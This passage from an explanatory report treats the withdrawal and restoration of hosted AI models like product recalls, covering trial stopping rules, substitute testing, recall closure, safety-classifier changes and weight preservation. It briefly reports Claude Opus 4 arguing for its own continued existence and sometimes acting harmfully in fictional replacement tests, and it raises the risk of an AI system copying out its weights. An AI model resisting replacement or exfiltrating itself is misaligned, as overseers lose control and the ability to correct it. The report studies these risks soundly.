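
*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says a trial needs an explicit stopping condition and someone with authority to stop it. It recommends recording the exact versions, start and end times, number of requests, any alerts, and any steps taken to undo damage. The agent must stay the same during the trial. If staff change its prompt, they are testing a new candidate and should start counting again.

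In an ordinary canary release, all traffic returns to the old version if the trial fails. After a withdrawal, the old version is no longer available, so staff or a queue must have room for the work if the substitute fails.

To guard against serious harm, the trial should end after a single attempt at a forbidden action, even if code blocked it. For lesser errors, the operator could end the trial if reviewers reject three of the first 30 proposals as unsafe. An agent with a 2% unsafe rate would trigger this rule in about 2% of trials, while one with a 15% rate would trigger it in about 85%.

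The rule for when to stop testing should be fixed in advance, because people who keep checking the results tend to stop when the numbers look convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated reviewers who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulated trials. A method designed for continuous checking achieved this in 99.5% of trials, although its intervals were wider.

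Abbas and colleagues note that human reviewers, both experts and beginners, tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. The operator can add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the approval queue, with payment disabled for those proposals, to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Both procedures applied to a refund agent

Suppose the online shop from the routing example qualified a substitute for its refund agent in advance, using 2,000 paired tasks for written work and another 2,000 for refunds, with a 1-point margin for each. The results below are invented.

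| Work | Tasks where only the old model was unsafe | Tasks where only the substitute was unsafe | Change in unsafe rate | Upper limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and draft replies | 22 | 18 | −0.2 points | +0.3 points | Pass |
| Refund decisions | 26 | 34 | +0.4 points | +1.04 points | Inconclusive |

For refunds, the change is (34 − 26) / 2,000, or 0.4 points. Its standard error is about 0.39 points, so the upper limit is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.39, or about 1.04 points, just over the margin. The interval also includes zero, so a report of "no significant difference" would have been accurate, but misleading because the test did not rule out a drop larger than the margin. If the substitute really is 0.4 points worse, the shop would need to test it on about 5,150 tasks for it to have an 80% chance of passing.

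The substitute never paid a customer twice in the 2,000 refund tasks. The true rate could still be 0.15%, which at 400 refunds a day would mean about four double payments a week. The shop therefore set its payment system to reject a second refund for the same item, whichever model is running.

When the provider withdraws the old model, this shop can immediately switch its written work to the substitute. Staff still send the replies, as assumed in the test, and they approve every refund.

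Suppose the shop had not tested any substitute. It removes the payment tool and runs 60 saved tasks. Three replies lack the order number that the shop's software needs, so the shop corrects the prompt and reruns all 60 tasks. This time every run is safe and readable. Staff then review 30 proposed refunds and reject one as unsafe, which does not trigger the stopping rule. But with one unsafe proposal in 30, the true rate of unsafe proposals could still be as high as about 15%.

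This shop can let the substitute look up orders and draft replies for staff to check, and try it on notes for 10% of cases. The substitute should not issue refunds alone in either shop. The prepared shop knows that the likely increase in errors is small and knows how many more tasks it needs to test, whereas the unprepared shop has ruled out only the possibility that the substitute is very unsafe.

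If the unprepared shop had stored the old model's results, it could still run the full comparison that week, since only the substitute would have to do the tasks. Without those results, it can't show that the substitute is as safe as the old model. It would have to set a fixed limit, such as wrong refunds in no more than 3% of cases, and test the substitute against that.

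## Restoring the model and closing the recall

An operator who has moved to a substitute still needs to know whether the old model is coming back, and the provider has to decide when it can stop pursuing customers who have not responded. Under the FDA's investigations manual, a recall is "completed" once the company has recovered, impounded or corrected all the product it could reasonably be expected to, but it is "terminated" only when FDA staff decide that the work is sufficient and notify the company in writing. A provider can take a hosted model out of use in an evening, but properly closing the recall may take weeks.

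### What has to happen before a recall ends

Until the FDA terminates a recall, the company sends the agency status reports, generally every two to four weeks. Section 7.53 of the eCFR, *Recall status reports*, lists six items for these reports. The last column of the table continues the invented Larch 3 example, two weeks after the shutdown.

| Item in section 7.53 | Equivalent for a hosted model | Larch 3 on March 17 |
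|---|---|---|
| Consignees notified, with date and method | Accounts notified, by each channel | 2,000 by email on March 3; 180 contacted again on March 4, 20 of them by phone |
| Consignees that responded, and product they had on hand | Replies, and programs that named the model | 1,560 replies, reporting 3,900 programs |
| Consignees that did not respond | Accounts that have not replied | 440 |
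| Product returned or corrected | Accounts that no longer call the model | 1,969 |
| Number and results of effectiveness checks | Results from the logs and follow-up calls | All 2,000 checked; 31 still call it, of which 27 run harmless monitoring scripts and 4 cannot be reached |
| Estimated time to completion | The same | March 31 |

Section 7.55, which FindLaw reprints, sets the test for termination. The company must have made "all reasonable efforts" to remove or correct the product, and it must be reasonable to assume that it has succeeded, to a degree that matches the hazard. The company can ask for termination in writing. For a model, the test comes down to three conditions:

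- The provider has fixed the cause and tested the fix, or has withdrawn the model permanently.
- It has reached the known users, including those who bought the model through a cloud platform or gateway, and told them what to do about past output.
- Calls to the old identifier have stopped, or the remaining ones get a clear error and the provider knows that no agent is stuck behind them.

The Larch 3 recall could end with the 27 monitoring scripts still running. The provider should try again to contact the four accounts it couldn't reach, and check whether their requests include tools. If the requests don't include tools and several attempts at contact fail, the provider has made a reasonable effort.

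Meeting the first condition requires finding the real cause. After a serious recall, FDA inspectors may check whether the company considered earlier complaints about similar problems and any change of process or staff around the time the fault appeared. For medical devices, they also ask whether a defective component is in the company's other products. An AI provider can likewise check its records for training and prompt changes made around the time the fault began, then test every other model that uses the same training data or safety classifier.

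The FDA counts a recall audit check as ineffective if the company's notice never reached the customer, even if the customer heard about the recall from the news and acted correctly. By this standard, if a developer learns of a model's withdrawal from a 404 error and fixes the program within minutes, the notice has still failed. That is the right way to count, because another developer's program may hide the error.

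A company recalling infant formula must continue the recall until it receives the FDA's final written notice. According to FindLaw's *Termination of an infant formula recall*, the agency can withhold the notice if stocks remain in distribution channels outside the company's direct control. A Class I model recall should be handled similarly. If a partner holds a copy of the weights, the provider should get written confirmation that the partner has disabled it. No American agency has the job of closing a model recall, so in a voluntary recall the provider should at least give the decision to someone who is not responsible for the model's sales.

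A provider can restore a model before it is ready to close the recall. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services on July 1, while customers of some cloud platforms were still waiting for it. A provider may also still be tracing bad output long after it has repaired the model.

### Why a restored model counts as a new version

Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind an identifier, so Fable 5 presumably returned with the weights it had in June. But it had a new safety classifier, and Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, found a large difference in its scores on one kind of work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July scores, given as percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt.

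| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.7 | 50.3 |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6 | 43.3 |

APEX-SWE tests software engineering, and its observability tasks involve finding a bug from the records of a running system. Fable 5's overall score fell by between 10 and 11 points to 54.8%, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends more debugging requests to Opus 4.8. This fits Anthropic's warning about false alarms, but Mercor does not report how many requests went to Opus 4.8. If the affected tasks were typical and Opus 4.8 did all the work on them, a drop that large would require about half of all tasks to go to Opus 4.8. Some of the drop may instead have come from switching models partway through a task.

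A law firm using Fable 5 for document work might have noticed no change, while a team using it to diagnose outages got a considerably worse tool under the same name. Each customer therefore has to repeat its own tests, starting with those for the original hazard. These should include variations on the reported fault, because a fix can block one technique but not similar ones.

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
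|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Refusals and fallbacks on saved tasks; complete runs in which the fallback model takes over midway |
| Routing | Which model answers, in each region; the safety tests for any new fallback |
| Usage limits or price | A run at normal volume; what the agent does when its allowance runs out |
| Weights | The full qualification, with a margin for each tool |
| Nothing, because only a legal order had ended | A short check of access, output format and tool calls |

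Usage limits belong in this table because they can stop an agent just as a fault can. McCann (2026) warned companies in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that once the introductory allowance ended, Fable 5 would not work on accounts without activated usage credits. The terms soon changed again. On July 18, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that its more expensive plans would include the model at 50% of their limits from July 20.

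The safeguards also kept changing after the model returned. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A medical application that measured its fallback rate in July would have had an outdated figure five weeks later. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score taken with the classifiers on "a moving target" because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Providers should therefore announce every material change to the safeguards. Anthropic learned this at Fable 5's launch, when it hid some limits on requests about developing frontier language models. It later apologised and decided to make them visible (Fortune, 2026).

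### Whether to keep the old identifier

Keeping the name lets customers' software resume without edits, which matters because most programs that Kim studied had the model's name in their source code. The old name is also still accurate if it refers only to the weights. Providers adjust safeguards so often that renaming the model each time would soon leave customers with a long list of nearly identical models. Anthropic kept Fable 5's name through the July and August changes and called its next release, on September 1, Fable 5.1.

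The main reason to give the corrected model a new name is safety. The recall notice told customers to stop using the old name. If that name starts working again, software that nobody repaired will be the first to resume, including forgotten agents whose owners ignored the notice. Customers' logs will also list results from before and after the correction under the same name, so a rise in errors will be harder to trace.

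A new name is the better choice for a restored model if the provider changed its weights or recalled it because of how it behaved. If the recall followed a legal order, or if only the safeguards changed, the provider can keep the old name as long as each customer has to switch the model back on and every reply includes a version number for the safeguards. These conditions would keep the change visible to the people who need to test it.

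### Reviewing the substitute's work

The operator also has to deal with what the substitute produced during the withdrawal. Food made with a recalled ingredient may not need its own recall if the manufacturer heated it enough to destroy the contamination. Similarly, work that a person or reliable code has already checked needs less attention than work that went straight into use.

Staff can find the substitute's work from the model name recorded with each step. They should begin with anything that can still cause harm.

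| Work | What to review |
|---|---|
| Decisions about people or money | Payments and approvals, and also refusals, which may have left someone without money or help they were due |
| Code | Changes to logins, permissions, payments and the tests themselves |
| Records | Duplicates, missing fields and entries that disagree with the source |
| Saved memory | Promises, rules and "facts" that later agents would rely on |

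Suppose the substitute wrote 6,000 case notes and staff check 300 at random. If six are wrong, the best estimate is 120 wrong notes in all, with a 95% range of roughly 45 to 260. The sample does not show which other notes are wrong, so staff should look for something the six have in common, such as a language or product, then search the remaining notes for it.

Memory needs separate handling because the restored model will treat the substitute's notes as its own. It may also pick up the substitute's habits from a transcript, as happened in the handover experiments. The operator can label the notes by model and date, keep them out of the agent's memory until someone has reviewed them, and then add only the facts.

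### Switching back

Returning to the original model is a second handover, with the same risks of repeated actions and lost reasoning. It can also happen automatically. Claude Code's fallback chain tries the user's first-choice model again at each new message, so a suspended model could take over a half-finished task as soon as it became available again. An operator should remove the model from fallback lists during a withdrawal and add it back deliberately.

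Short tasks can finish on the substitute while new ones start on the restored model. A long task should move only when its state is clear, such as after a completed batch. The restored model may still be able to read its earlier reasoning, which describes the files and records as they were before the withdrawal, so the handover note should list everything that has changed since.

Unlike in the first switch, both models are now running, so the operator can compare them on the same tasks and use an ordinary canary release. It should keep the substitute qualified afterwards. McCann notes that the rules on when the US government can suspend a model were still unsettled when Fable 5 returned.

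### Keeping the withdrawn model

Investigators need the withdrawn model to reproduce the fault, test a proposed fix and check whether disputed output came from it. FDA investigators take an official sample of a recalled product when necessary, even if the company will destroy the rest. A sample of a model has to include the classifiers, standing instructions, settings and logs from the time as well as the weights, because without them investigators may be unable to recreate what users experienced.

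Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It gave four reasons:

- Research on past models is still valuable.
- Some users value particular models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced, which Anthropic called its most speculative reason.
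- The prospect of replacement can itself affect safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and sometimes behaved harmfully when the scenario left it no other option.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a report on its deployment. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) repeats the commitment to preserve model weights, except in "extreme cases" such as a legal duty to delete them. It adds that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even if the company no longer exists.

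A developer can preserve a model's weights without offering the model to customers. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, remains available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, but Anthropic does not commit to keeping other models available in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that a model with extremely dangerous abilities may be too risky to keep, because someone could steal the weights or an AI system could copy them out. A reader suggested in the discussion that such models be stored encrypted and offline, as laboratories keep smallpox, so that researchers could learn how the danger arose. Haggstrom agreed that this might sometimes be right but did not want an earlier promise to distort the decision. His objection has some force, since Anthropic's only example of an extreme case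 is a legal one. For most recalls, though, the evidence is worth keeping. The provider can hold a single isolated copy, require two people to approve access, and set a date to reconsider keeping it.

No other large provider of hosted models appears to have published a commitment equivalent to Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz judged in November 2025 that it went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard API, but this definition doesn't specify what happens to the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to publish a clear policy on this. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, so it had evidently kept that model at least until then.

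### What a closing report should contain

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers a partial model. Companies that sign it must report serious incidents to the authorities, with a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines for the first report:

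| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Officials receive updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A precautionary withdrawal, made before anyone has come to harm, might not require a report.

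A public report on a withdrawal should also cover what happened to the people who depended on the model. The table shows how much of this the providers have published for the two best-documented cases.

| Contents | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the decision, notice, cut-off and return | Mostly; the API cut-off comes from Willison's log | Dates and approximate times |
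| Number of accounts and users affected | No | No |
| Share of traffic rerouted, and to which model | No share; Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 | All of it, to the previous version |
| Incidents on the substitute | Separate status reports, without causes | No |
| Results of effectiveness checks | No | No |
| Cause and correction | Yes, in outline | Yes, in outline |

No provider appears to have published effectiveness checks for any withdrawal. The closest equivalent is Kim's count of late migrations on GitHub, but Kim was an outsider who could see only public code.

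The report should also name whoever ran each test and state which conditions are binding. Accounts of Fable 5's return differ on both points. McCann credits CAISI with confirming that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic gives the figure without attributing it to CAISI. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes Anthropic's promises to look for its own security flaws, coordinate launches with the government and report malicious use as conditions of the return, while Anthropic describes its work with the government as a mix of existing collaboration and new proposals. Customers would want to know which description is right so they can judge whether the model might be withdrawn again.

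Providers have some good reasons to withhold information. Details of a jailbreak could help attackers before other companies have fixed the same weakness, and exact traffic figures are commercially sensitive. Providers can still publish the percentage of accounts that received the notice, the percentage still calling the old name a week later, and the substitute's error rate in the meantime.
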